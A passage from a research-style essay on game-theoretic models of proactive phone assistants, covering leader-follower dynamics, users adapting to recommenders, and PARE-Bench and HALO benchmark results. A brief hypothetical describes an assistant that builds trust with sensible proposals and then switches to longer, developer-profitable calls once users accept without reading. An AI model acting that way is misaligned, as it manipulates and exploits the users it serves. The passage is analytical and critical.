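A phone would often fail the check, which requires at least as many distinguishable first actions as goals. One email may allow a dozen goals but only three or four likely first taps. Signalling also has a drawback if a user who wants to decline John's meeting has to skip looking for a conflict. The earlier calculation shows that signalling can still be worthwhile when it takes some effort, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

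### What if users aren't signalling?

R3 can make bad mistakes with a human who isn't trying to signal. Someone who ignores the robot and wants an L may well start with the side block, and R3 will then confidently build the wide shape. With b = 0.2 and robots that make no random mistakes, the average scores are as follows.

| | Human ignores the robot (H0) | Human signals (H2) |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot (R1) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
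| Robot that expects signals (R3) | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a signalling human with a literal robot always scores at least as well as a human who ignores the robot with a robot that expects signals. The literal robot is by definition the best response to a human who ignores it, so replacing it with one that expects signals can't raise the score. If the robot stays literal, replacing that human with one who signals can't lower the score, because the signalling human is trying to do better with exactly that robot. A designer who is unsure whether users will signal therefore risks less by choosing the literal robot.

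They also tested the idea on data from 60 people who moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could either be safe or deduct points. Half of the experiment rewarded people only for their own route. In the other half, they also earned points if another person learned from their route which colours were safe. The robots then had to infer which colours were safe.

As predicted, the robot that expected signals did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the robot that expected signals when people were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that the model of a teacher was the better description of only 70% of the people in the teaching half. But when Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the robot that expected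 signals still did better, so the real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects signals gives people more control, however accurate its model of them is. In the block example, someone who wants the wide shape can always get it from R3 by starting at the side, but can never get it from R1 if b is below one third. This is true, but it concerns whether a person who knows how the robot works can steer it, while Milli and Dragan ask which robot scores better when the designer has misjudged people. The reply is probably more convincing for an assistant that someone uses every day than for one they are trying for the first time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, so they have no evidence that people would learn the signals.

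The share of users who must signal to justify R3 depends on the payoffs. In the block example, R3 scores better than R1 on average only if more than half of the humans signal. In the example of John's meeting, the assistant with an initial belief of 0.75, which proposes scheduling even after the user opens a reply, earns 1.75 points per email. An assistant that treated a reply as a clear no would earn 1.65 with users who follow their habits and 2.25 with users who signal, so it would score better on average if more than one user in six signalled.

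### Do people really adapt?

The best evidence comes from recommendation algorithms, which many people have used for years. These algorithms choose songs or videos instead of offering to do tasks, but like a proactive assistant, they infer people's preferences from their behavior.

For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The player picked songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in what the researchers had told them. People told about likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

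The researchers also promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end. Those participants used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest, and skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide the algorithm with more information, much as the human in the office supplies example gave up 0.02.

Cen and colleagues argue that hints in the experimenter's instructions can't fully explain people's behavior, because people told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes. If people adapt to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising.

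The researchers then asked participants whether they try to "talk" to algorithms or hide things from them in daily life. About 47% clearly described doing so, 28% didn't, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied a lot across ten separate sessions.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a similar share in a survey of 100 TikTok users in the United States, nearly 60% of whom said they act to influence their future feed. For example, 21% make sure to watch things they want more of, and 17% use likes, follows and similar feedback. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, a 2025 study of user feedback, describes earlier research in which TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared to make their feeds match their identities.

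Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither shows that people's efforts worked. The experiment is stronger evidence that people change their behaviour, but it also does not show whether they got better recommendations. A modeller can most safely conclude that a substantial share of users will adapt to what they believe about an assistant, and that those beliefs may be wrong.

Haupt and colleagues also model why adapting can hurt the people who do it. In their model, the platform's interests match each user's exactly, but it has to tell groups of users apart. People with minority tastes watch extra videos of the kind their group prefers, including some they don't enjoy, and may avoid popular videos they would like. The platform then overestimates how extreme the group's tastes are, so other members are harder to recognise unless they exaggerate too.

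A user might similarly refuse a proposal to schedule John's meeting, even though they want the help, because they fear that accepting will bring many more proposals like it. An assistant that took the refusal at face value would wrongly conclude that the user doesn't want help scheduling meetings. Haupt and colleagues suggest that platforms promise not to learn from some choices, and an assistant could make the same promise for a single proposal.

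### When the algorithm has a different aim

Users have a stronger reason to adapt when their interests conflict with the system's. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies an algorithm that aims to keep people engaged for as long as possible. It models the interaction as a Stackelberg game with the users as leaders.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone who is working wants calm music but also loves a particular singer, whose songs are distracting. They listen for longer when the singer comes on, so the algorithm tends to play the singer. To get calm music, they have to refuse songs they would have enjoyed.

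Say that calm music is worth 10 to the user at each step and the singer 8. If the user always accepts the singer, they get 8 at every step. If they refuse, they get 0 now and 10 at every later step, provided that the algorithm learns from the refusal. Let γ be the weight that the user gives to each step relative to the one before. Refusing is then better if

10γ > 8

or if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1 / (1 − γ), which here is 5 steps. In general, with r(b) for the better content and r(a) for the tempting content, the horizon has to be longer than

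r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If the singer were worth 9, the user would have to look 10 steps ahead. People with shorter horizons give in, and the algorithm gets what it was designed for even though they are the leaders. (The formula applies when other users' behaviour favours the tempting content so strongly that occasional refusals aren't enough.)

A small extra effort by the user can shorten the required horizon. Suppose the app has a "not this" button. The algorithm observes when the user presses it, and the user loses 1 point for each press. Suppose also that the user listens to the singer for twice as long as to calm music. Shirali's formula then gives a required horizon of 3.5 steps instead of 5. The user can press the button and still listen to some of the singer's songs, so signalling no longer means giving up all the enjoyment. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the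 algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.

The same reasoning applies to the assistant that favours long video calls. Its proposal of 50 minutes leaves the user no better off than the default, so the user loses nothing by refusing. If the assistant responds to refusals by proposing shorter meetings, a user who cares at all about the next meeting should refuse. A proposal of 45 minutes is slightly better than the default, so the user has to look a little further ahead for refusing to be worthwhile.

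### One assistant for several people

So far the assistant has served one user, but a family or an office may share an assistant, and its members may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise some combination of their payoffs, such as the sum. Each person cares only about their own payoff, so the players no longer all share the same payoff, and people may mislead the robot.

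For example, an assistant has to choose a day for an office meeting. It observes when five colleagues hold their own meetings, treats each person's most frequent day as a vote, and picks the day with the most votes. Two people favour Monday and two favour Tuesday. Ana likes Wednesday best (worth 4 to her), then Tuesday (3), and dislikes Monday (0). If she honestly holds her own meetings on Wednesdays, Monday and Tuesday tie and the assistant picks one of them at random, which is worth 1.5 to her on average. If she holds her meetings on Tuesdays instead, Tuesday wins and she gets 3.

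Better software can't remove this problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care much more about what the robot does later than about what they do while it is learning. Then a deterministic robot can't give everyone a policy that is best whatever the others do, unless it chooses between just two outcomes or lets one person decide.

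They also simulated the problem on a small grid with two humans and a robot. The first human mainly valued two of the grid's three features. When the second human valued one of those two, the first did best by behaving honestly. When the second human valued only the third feature, the first did better by taking a misleading route, which pulled the robot's estimate towards the first human's preferences.

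Fickinger and colleagues find that what a user loses by pretending gives some protection against it. Ana loses 1 point each week that she holds her own meeting on Tuesday instead of Wednesday. If the assistant observes for one week, she gains 1.5 points by pretending and loses 1. If it observes for five weeks, she has to pretend in at least three of them and loses 3 points, so she does better by being honest. They prove more generally that largely dishonest policies stop being worthwhile as the observation period gets longer. But the protection depends on how much the user could gain. If the assistant were choosing a day for a meeting that takes place every week for a year, Ana would have good reason to pretend for all five weeks.

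Honesty isn't always best for the group either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, a 2025 game-theoretic paper, studies recommendation systems that do little exploring. If everyone rates content truthfully, the majority get their favourite items and the minority get popular items they don't like. The majority can improve the minority's recommendations by rating niche items higher than they think those items deserve.

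### Hiding and waiting

A user can also respond to an assistant by withholding information from it. In Cen and colleagues' survey, people described browsing in private mode, keeping several accounts, and not clicking "like" on songs they enjoyed. In Haupt and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 100 respondents said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode. Ten of them would watch content they currently avoid, often because it is embarrassing. Nine would watch videos that would otherwise clog their feed, and nine wanted to explore.

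In the example of John's meeting, suppose the user can hide by dealing with the email on a computer that the assistant doesn't observe. The assistant keeps its initial belief of 0.6 and makes a proposal. Compared with following their habits in view of the assistant, users who hide fare as follows.

| | In view | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to schedule | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Wants to decline | −0.6 | −2.0 |
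| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Someone who hides for reasons unrelated to the meeting loses 0.2 points on average. But users who want the meeting gain by hiding, because they always get a proposal, while users who want to decline lose. If mainly users who want the meeting hide, a missing observation becomes evidence that the user wants to schedule, so an assistant shouldn't assume that gaps in its data are uninformative. PARE can't represent this because its assistant observes every user action. A modeller would have to add actions that the assistant doesn't see.

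Users may also do nothing and wait for help. A user who wants the meeting and expects a proposal gains 3 points by waiting for it, minus any loss from the delay. But at a belief of 0.6, an assistant that can propose later also does better by waiting to see what the user opens. Each could then wait for the other until PARE's ten turns run out.

To avoid this, the assistant can treat a pause as an action with its own probabilities. Suppose half of the users who want to schedule pause after reading the email, but only a tenth of those who want to decline do. A pause then raises the assistant's belief that the user wants to schedule from 0.6 to 0.88, and the assistant should propose. In practice a pause is weaker evidence, because people also pause for reasons unrelated to the email.

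There is less evidence about users waiting for an assistant to act than about users hiding from it. Cen and colleagues' participants always had a song playing, and Haupt and colleagues asked about watching videos, so neither study could show whether people leave work undone in the hope that software will finish it. A developer could test for this by comparing how long people take to start on an email before and after they get an assistant, and by checking whether they delay most on the tasks it usually offers to do.

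## Checking who really leads

To lead in the strict sense, a player must have its own objective, commit to an action or policy that the other player can observe or learn, and choose it by anticipating the other player's response. A user who opens the calendar to prompt a proposal from the assistant is leading it, as firm 1 led firm 2, but a user who opens the calendar out of habit is only moving first.

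### PARE's user as a leader

PARE's user moves first but only partly meets these conditions. The formal definition gives each player its own actions and observations, but it includes only one pair of rewards, success and acceptance, which Nathani and colleagues use to score the assistant. Success depends on the user's goals, so a modeller could treat it as the user's payoff too, but then both players would share a payoff that leaves out the user's effort and the annoyance of being interrupted. Acceptance makes no sense as the user's payoff, because a user who maximised it would accept every proposal.

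The user does commit to single actions. By the time the assistant moves, the user has already opened John's email. Committing to a policy would mean following a rule the assistant could rely on, such as opening the calendar only when the user wants the meeting. The user simulator's instructions stay the same throughout a test, which one could call a committed policy. But Nathani and colleagues wrote those instructions to imitate a careful person, not to get the user the best result given how assistants respond.

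The definition does not include foresight. The user simulator has a goal and chooses its next action based on what it has seen and done so far. A language model might still anticipate the assistant's proposals, but the formal model doesn't require it to. In the calendar example, users who chose their first tap with the assistant's response in mind raised the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.8. PARE would show a similar gain only if the simulator happened to anticipate the assistant's response.

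Nathani and colleagues don't compute an equilibrium either. They run different language models as the assistant and compare the scores. This is a reasonable way to rank assistants, but it doesn't show that either player is making a best response. Their main argument for testing with an active user is that an assistant's behaviour shapes the user's, which describes a follower at least as well as a leader. They also write that the task can be modelled as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the user's goals. That model fits their experiments better than a Stackelberg game does, because they study only the assistant's choices.

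The Stackelberg label still means that the user acts first in each turn and the assistant sees this action before choosing its own. But it doesn't guarantee the results that hold for strict leaders, such as doing at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium.

### The Stackelberg POMDP

PARE takes the name "Stackelberg POMDP" from a framework whose leader does meet the strict definition. *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of that framework. It was published in October, six months after PARE, which cites an earlier version. The paper addresses how a leader can learn the best policy to commit to when the followers are also still learning.

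Each training episode has two phases. In the response phase, the followers learn about the leader's policy by querying it with a situation and receiving the action the leader would take. The leader earns nothing during this phase. In the reward phase, the followers stop learning, everyone plays the game from the start, and the leader's rewards count.

Suppose firm 1 in the market example has a policy of making 6 units. In the response phase, firm 2 tries making 2, 3 and 4 units against it, earns 8, 9 and 8, and settles on 3. In the reward phase, firm 1 earns 18. If firm 1's policy were to make 4 units, firm 2 would settle on 4 and firm 1 would earn only 16. After enough episodes, firm 1 learns to make 6. Firm 2's learning is part of firm 1's environment, so firm 1 faces a POMDP with a single decision-maker, and standard learning methods apply.

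Firm 1 could do even better by cheating, making 6 units while firm 2 is learning and then cutting back to 4.5 in the reward phase. But firm 2 would then be responding to a policy that firm 1 doesn't follow, so this isn't a commitment. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prevent this by requiring a policy they call memoryless, under which the leader behaves the same way in both phases. The leader may use everything it has observed in the current game, but not the record of earlier queries, which would reveal whether the followers are still learning.

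Their main theorem is that every policy the leader could commit to in the original game corresponds to a memoryless policy in the Stackelberg POMDP with the same expected reward, and vice versa. The best memoryless policy is therefore also the leader's best commitment. In the proof, the leader answers queries during the response phase with the policy it will actually use, so the followers end up responding as they would to the real commitment. The response phase adds no rewards, and the reward phase is an ordinary play of the game against those followers, so the expected reward is the same as in the original game.

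The followers don't have to be perfectly rational, which suits a model of phone users. The theorem holds for any response procedure that learns about the leader only through a limited number of queries. But the leader's commitment is best only against followers who use the assumed procedure. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also warn that a leader may exploit errors in a simulation of its followers.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. In one experiment, an online shop learned which of two sellers to display while the sellers' pricing algorithms adapted to its rule. On average, the learned rules gave consumers 8.4% more benefit than the best fixed price cap, but five of the 25 training runs did worse than the cap.

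Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that learning only from the reward phase can push the leader's policy in the wrong direction. The leader's answers during the response phase earn nothing at the time, but they shape how the followers behave later.

In a Stackelberg POMDP, the leader is the player who solves the problem. In PARE the leader would be the user, but Nathani and colleagues are testing the assistant, so the roles are reversed. PARE also has no phase in which the assistant adapts to a user's policy before the rewards count.

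### A trade with the same rules and a different leader

Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured what leadership is worth in a modified version of the arcade shooting game *Space Invaders*. Two AI agents, a seller and a buyer, each play their own copy and start without ammunition. Five times during the game, the seller receives one bullet. The seller names a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer names the most it will pay. If the price is within that limit, the buyer buys the bullet at the seller's price. The seller's game points count for a tenth as much as the buyer's, so a trade can usually benefit both.

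These rules stay the same throughout, and only the agent that commits to its policy first changes. The follower has trained in advance against many possible commitments, and it receives the leader's five prices or limits before the game begins. The final averages over 25 training runs for each arrangement were as follows.

| | Seller leads | Buyer leads |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | 0.656 | 0.235 |
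| Seller's payoff | 3.281 | 1.173 |
| Buyer's payoff | 1.019 | 2.425 |

Before training, every leader named 0.5, and the average price was 0.500 when the seller led and 0.426 when the buyer led. Training then moved the price towards the point where the follower would refuse to trade. In a separate check, a seller who was following kept its bullets when the buyer's limit was 0.1 but sold all five when it was 0.2 or more. After training, leading buyers paid 0.235, just above 0.2. Nearly all of the seller's payoff came from trade, since five bullets at 0.656 bring in 3.28.

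To identify the leader, one has to look at how each side's policy came about. Someone who watched a single trade would see a price, a limit and perhaps a sale, but couldn't tell from their order which agent was leading. The same applies to a single interaction between a phone user and an assistant.

### Sessions and weeks

Within a session, the user acts and the assistant responds, as in PARE's turns. Over weeks, the developer moves first by releasing an assistant with a fixed policy, and users gradually find out what it does and adjust to it. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) model a similar process with robots in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*. People often start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do, learn from what happens, and partly adapt to the robot.

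On this longer time scale, the developer commits first and the users respond. If the developer also chose the policy by predicting how users would respond, the developer is a leader in the strict sense. By opening the calendar to get a proposal, a user leads the assistant in that session and also follows the developer, because the user has learned the released policy and adapted to it.

In the earlier case, users want to schedule the meeting 75% of the time. An assistant that always proposes scheduling earns 1.75 points per email. One that proposes it only after the user opens the calendar earns 1.65 while users keep their habits, but 2.25 once they adapt.

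A developer who tested both policies for a few days would choose to propose every time, but one who foresaw that users would learn to signal with their first tap would choose to wait for the calendar. Waiting remains the better policy even if changing a habit takes effort. Subtracting 0.6 points each time a user departs from habit leaves an average of about 2.1 points.

This choice has the form of a Stackelberg POMDP with the developer as leader. The users' first weeks are the response phase and their later use is the reward phase. Unlike in the formal version, the early weeks matter to real users, so a developer might accept a slightly worse policy that people can learn quickly.

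The developer leads only if the policy stays the same long enough for users to learn it. If the developer keeps retraining the assistant on users' recent behaviour while they are still adjusting to its previous version, the situation is closer to that of the two firms that adjusted in turn and ended up making 4 units each.

A developer could also break the commitment on purpose. If long video calls earn the developer money, the assistant might propose sensible 30-minute calls until users accept without reading, then propose 50-minute ones. The requirement to behave the same way in both phases rules this out in theory, but in practice phone users depend on the developer's reputation or on noticing the change.

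### The same costs with different learning rules

When a person and a machine have different interests, the way the machine adapts can determine who leads. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, showed this in three online experiments with 20 people each. (*Scientific Reports* published the work in August 2025.)

Each participant moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that the machine chose and the participant couldn't see. The machine had a cost of its own, and lower was better for both:

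human's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

These functions were the same in all three experiments. Only the machine's learning rule differed, and it never used the human's cost function.

In the first experiment, the machine kept changing m in the direction that lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. For any h, its best response is m = h. At the slowest setting, m simply stayed at −0.2, and participants settled close to −0.2 as well, which is the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, m matched h almost at once. Putting m = h into the human's cost gives

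0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096

which is lowest at h = 0.2, and that is about where participants ended up. They had become leaders, although their only instruction was to keep the bar small. A machine that responds quickly and predictably makes it easy for a person to discover how it responds.

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how strongly the participant's action responded to its own. It then adopted the best policy given this estimate, and repeated the process ten times as participants adjusted. The outcome moved towards an equilibrium in which each side's estimate of the other is correct and its policy is best given that estimate. Participants did better as a result, and the machine did worse. The shift was statistically significant in the players' policies but not in their actions.

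In the third experiment, the machine set m to L × h. It tried slightly different values of L and moved L in whichever direction lowered its own cost. With this rule, the human's cost contains the term

(2/15 − 22L/75) × h

When L is 5/11, this term disappears, and the rest of the human's cost is lowest at h = 0. The machine's cost is also lowest when h and m are both 0. The outcome moved close to that point, and the machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the minimum.

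Participants in the third experiment still chose the best position they could, given the machine's rule. At each moment, the machine responded to the participant's cursor, but from one trial to the next, the machine chose the rule and the participant adapted to it, so the machine led. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, because the leader commits to a way of responding instead of to an action. This gives the leader more power. If the machine had committed to a single value of m, its lowest possible cost would have been 0.016, at m = −0.08.

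The costs at each theoretical outcome are as follows.

| Outcome | h | m | Human's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Both estimate each other correctly | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

These costs are computed by putting each h and m into the two functions. They are not averages of what the participants scored.

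The human does worse at the machine's optimum than when leading, but much better than at the Nash equilibrium. Because people can be better off being led than if nobody led, a developer can't tell who is leading just by checking whether users are better off than before.

Each experiment lasted about 10 to 14 minutes, and Chasnov and colleagues designed the cost functions to make the outcomes distinct. Unlike the participants, a phone user has no bar showing how well things are going, and may need weeks to learn an assistant's policy. So the experiments show that a machine can take the lead by choosing how it responds, but they don't show how often this happens with real assistants.

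In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), Isa, Wu and colleagues repeated the test of different adaptation speeds in three versions with more dimensions, each with 30 people. Outcomes again moved from the Nash equilibrium towards the human-led equilibrium as the machine adapted faster.

Another 30 people saw a display that also coloured the positions around the cursor by cost, which moved the outcomes back towards Nash. The colours showed the cost of each nearby position if the machine's action stayed the same, so they may have encouraged people to overlook its response. This suggests that showing an assistant's users more information won't necessarily help them lead. They need to know how the assistant will respond. Both studies come from the University of Washington, so a replication by another group would be useful.

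### When the payoffs are the same

Leading gave the *Space Invaders* agents an advantage over each other because they had different payoffs. If a user and an assistant have exactly the same payoff, neither can gain at the other's expense. Let u(x, y) be the shared payoff when the user chooses x and the assistant chooses y, and suppose for now that both know u. If the user leads, the result is the left side of this equation, and if the assistant leads, it is the right side:

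max over x of (max over y of u(x, y)) = max over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

Both sides equal the highest value of u over all pairs of choices. So it makes no difference who leads.

Having somebody move first can still matter, because it helps the two coordinate. Suppose John needs an answer, and either the user or the assistant can send it. The shared payoff is 4 if exactly one of them does, 0 if neither does, and −1 if both do and John gets two messages. If they choose at the same time and have no way to tell their roles apart, their best equilibrium is for each to send the answer with probability 4/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.8. If either one moves first and the other sees it, they get 4.

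Order also matters when only the user knows the goal. An assistant that moves second can learn about the goal from the user's first tap, as in the calendar example, and both players benefit.

Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) tested a case of this kind in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, where the human and the machine shared a cost function that only the human could see. In the simplest version, the machine first held its action fixed, then varied it with the human's action, and used the human's responses to improve its estimate of the best pair of actions. In theory, the error halves each round after the first. In the experiment, the estimates rapidly approached the human's optimum, both for the 80 people who played this version and for the 20 people in each of three versions with more dimensions.

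The machine chose the policy and the human responded, as in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, where the machine reached its own optimum. This time the human got the best possible result, because the experimenters had given both the same cost function. But an assistant trained to get its suggestions accepted shares only part of its user's payoff, so who leads can matter again.

### Inferring the roles from behaviour

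A developer can sometimes infer from a user's actions whether the user is leading. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, do this for a self-driving car that has to merge into traffic near a human driver. The car compares two predictions of what the driver will do:

follower: the best path for the driver, given the car's path

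leader: the best path for the driver, given how the car would respond to it

The car uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the driver's role, and it also estimates how closely the driver fits either role. If the driver fits neither, the car goes back to guarding against anything the driver could physically do. A similar fallback would be useful for an assistant, since some users will behave in ways that no leader-follower model predicts. The assistant would wait, or ask before acting.

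For John's email, a developer can compare a user who follows habits with one who foresees the assistant's response. Out of habit, a user who wants a meeting opens the calendar first with probability 0.8. Suppose a user who foresees the proposal does so with probability 0.95, allowing for a few slips. If the user opened the calendar first for all of the last ten meetings they scheduled, the chance of this is about 11% for a user with habits and 60% for one with foresight, so the evidence favours foresight by more than five to one. But some people always check their calendars, with or without an assistant, so the developer would need to know what this user did before getting the assistant.

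Roles can also change during an interaction. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) simulates a self-driving car and a human driver approaching an intersection. The driver guesses whether the car will lead or follow and tends to take the other role. The car uses this tendency to plan movements that persuade the driver to give way. The paper defines a follower more loosely than the strict definition does, as a player who picks the plan with the best worst case instead of a best response. Still, an assistant that made proposals often enough might similarly turn a user who starts tasks into one who mostly answers proposals.

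### Choosing between the models

A modeller can choose between a single-agent POMDP, an assistance game and a Stackelberg game in four steps:

1. Fix the time scale. It might be a single session, or the months after a release.
2. Ask whether users would change their policy over that time if the assistant had a different one. Answering a different proposal differently doesn't count, because a policy already covers that. If users wouldn't change, treat them as part of the environment and use a single-agent POMDP.
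3. If users would change, write down a payoff for each side, including the user's effort and anything the developer gains. If the payoffs are the same, or nearly so, and only the user knows the goal, use an assistance game.
4. If the payoffs differ, find out who commits to a policy first and can foresee the response. That player leads a Stackelberg game. If nobody does, look for a Nash equilibrium instead.

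A single-agent POMDP is enough to model PARE's experiments, because the user simulator gets the same instructions with every assistant and ten turns are too few for it to learn a new policy. An assistance game better fits a helpful assistant that someone has used for months. If the developer earns money from long video calls, the right model is a Stackelberg game with the developer as leader.

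## Testing the model with simulated and real users

The easiest way to test a proactive assistant is with a recording. A developer records people at work, pauses the recording at some point and has the assistant choose what to do next. A judge then decides whether the person would have welcomed that action. This is a reasonable test of a single decision, but it can't test a game, because the user's next move in a game depends on what the assistant has just done, and a recorded user does the same thing regardless.

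### What a recording leaves out

In the earlier case where users want 75% of the meetings, always proposing works better while they keep their habits, but waiting for them to open the calendar works better once they learn to signal with their first tap. Always proposing would look better in a recording made before users had an assistant, however long the recording was, because they had nothing to signal to.

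Lu and colleagues tested assistants on 233 recorded events. They trained a separate model on human judgements to predict whether the user would accept each proposal, and used its predictions in place of responses from users. Making no proposal counted as correct when the user needed no help.

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead used twenty human annotators to assess 8,000 responses from ten models. Before each response, the software reset the simulated apps and replayed a fixed list of events, so an assistant's earlier actions could not affect what came next. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave acceptable responses 72.88% of the time. Of the responses that the annotators rejected, 61.20% came too early or went too far.

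Replaying fixed events makes comparisons fair because different models face the same moments. At 623 shared moments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervention rate was 29 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's, and its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower. But Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits how users respond and the cumulative effect of repeated interventions. An annotator can judge whether a reminder is reasonable, but can't tell how a user would react to it after four others that morning.

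### PARE-Bench

Nathani and colleagues built PARE-Bench, a set of 143 tasks on PARE's simulated phone, so that the user could respond. A coding agent drafted the tasks, and the researchers checked each one. In one task, an email sets a budget for the user's apartment search. The assistant should notice that some of the saved apartments are over budget and offer to remove them.

GPT-5-mini played the user, and seven other models played the assistant. Each assistant attempted every task four times, with a limit of ten turns per run. The proposal rate is the share of turns in which the assistant proposed something.

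| Assistant | Success rate | Proposal rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 19.1% | 67.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 16.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash completed the same number of tasks, but Claude interrupted the user less. GPT-5 made proposals more than twice as often as Claude, and the user accepted most of them. If their runs were about equally long, the user accepted roughly twice as many proposals from GPT-5 as from Claude, yet GPT-5 completed fewer tasks. So even a simulated user told to be strict accepts many proposals that don't lead to success.

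The success rate counts the combined work of user and assistant, and the comparison includes no run without an assistant. The simulated user would probably have finished very few tasks alone, since the success rate was only 3.0% with Gemma, which gave hardly any useful help. That isn't surprising, because a run allows ten turns with one step per turn, and scheduling John's meeting by hand takes six steps after reading the email.

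Claude succeeded at least once on 60.8% of the tasks but all four times on only 18.2%. Nathani and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of inconsistency, but inconsistency is only part of the explanation. If every task were equally hard and each run had an independent 42% chance of success, Claude would have succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks and all four times on 3%. The real figures are much closer together, so the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty.

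For the smaller models, carrying out the task was often harder than finding it. The user accepted 63.7% of Qwen's proposals, but Qwen's success rate was only 18.5%. Claude's success rate stayed between 40% and 45% even when tools failed 40% of the time.

Newer models have superseded all seven of these, but nobody seems to have published PARE-Bench scores for their successors. The closest recent results come from different tests. In HALO, Claude Opus 5.5 gave acceptable responses 69.75% of the time, a little behind Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) ran assistants through simulated weeks and scored how well they found and did useful work. Claude Opus 5 led with 65.1 out of 100, but it matched the user's preference about when to ask first only 52.4% of the time. These scores can't be compared directly with PARE's 42%, but they suggest that newer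 assistants still have trouble judging when to step in and how far to go.

### When the user goes to check

Nathani and colleagues sorted the user's reactions to every proposal, including the "gather context" cases, in which the user looks for more information before answering.

| The user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepts directly | 72.1% | 64.1% | 16.0% |
| refuses directly | 7.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
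| gathers context | 17.8% | 23.4% | 74.7% |
| runs out of turns | 2.3% | 5.1% | 2.8% |

Claude and GPT-5 had almost the same refusal rate, so most of the difference between them comes from proposals that the user wasn't ready to answer. The user accepted 71% of the Gemma proposals they answered directly, but they didn't directly answer three quarters of Gemma's proposals, so the 71% figure alone would be badly misleading.

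Nathani and colleagues conclude that most of Gemma's proposals came too early. This is plausible, because Gemma looked things up only 8.8 times per task, compared with 20.2 for Claude. But a user might also ignore a proposal because it is vague or irrelevant. A developer could test which explanation is right by holding the same proposal back until the user has read the email. If the user then accepts it, the original proposal was ignored because it came too early.

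The ten-turn limit may make early proposals look worse than they are. When the user went to check, they ran out of turns before answering in 65.6% of cases with Claude and 79.5% with Gemma. These unanswered proposals make up about 12% of all Claude's proposals and 59% of Gemma's, and the acceptance rate counts them all against the assistant.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. When the user checked and did reach an answer, it was yes in 87% of Claude's cases and about half of Gemma's. If the unfinished cases had gone the same way, Claude's acceptance rate would have been about 88% instead of 78%, and Gemma's about 53% instead of 18%. Claude would still be well ahead, but the gap would shrink from 60 points to 35. This probably flatters both models, since a user who is still looking after several turns may have doubts, or may be doing the task by hand. (Gemma's published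 figures also don't quite fit together. Its direct and later acceptances add up to about 23.5% of its proposals, not 17.6%.)

### Changing the simulated user

Nathani and colleagues repeated the test on 50 of the tasks with three different models simulating the user. Each cell gives the assistant's success rate, followed by its acceptance rate.

| Assistant | GPT-5-mini as user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as user | Qwen 3 4B as user |
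|---|---|---|---|
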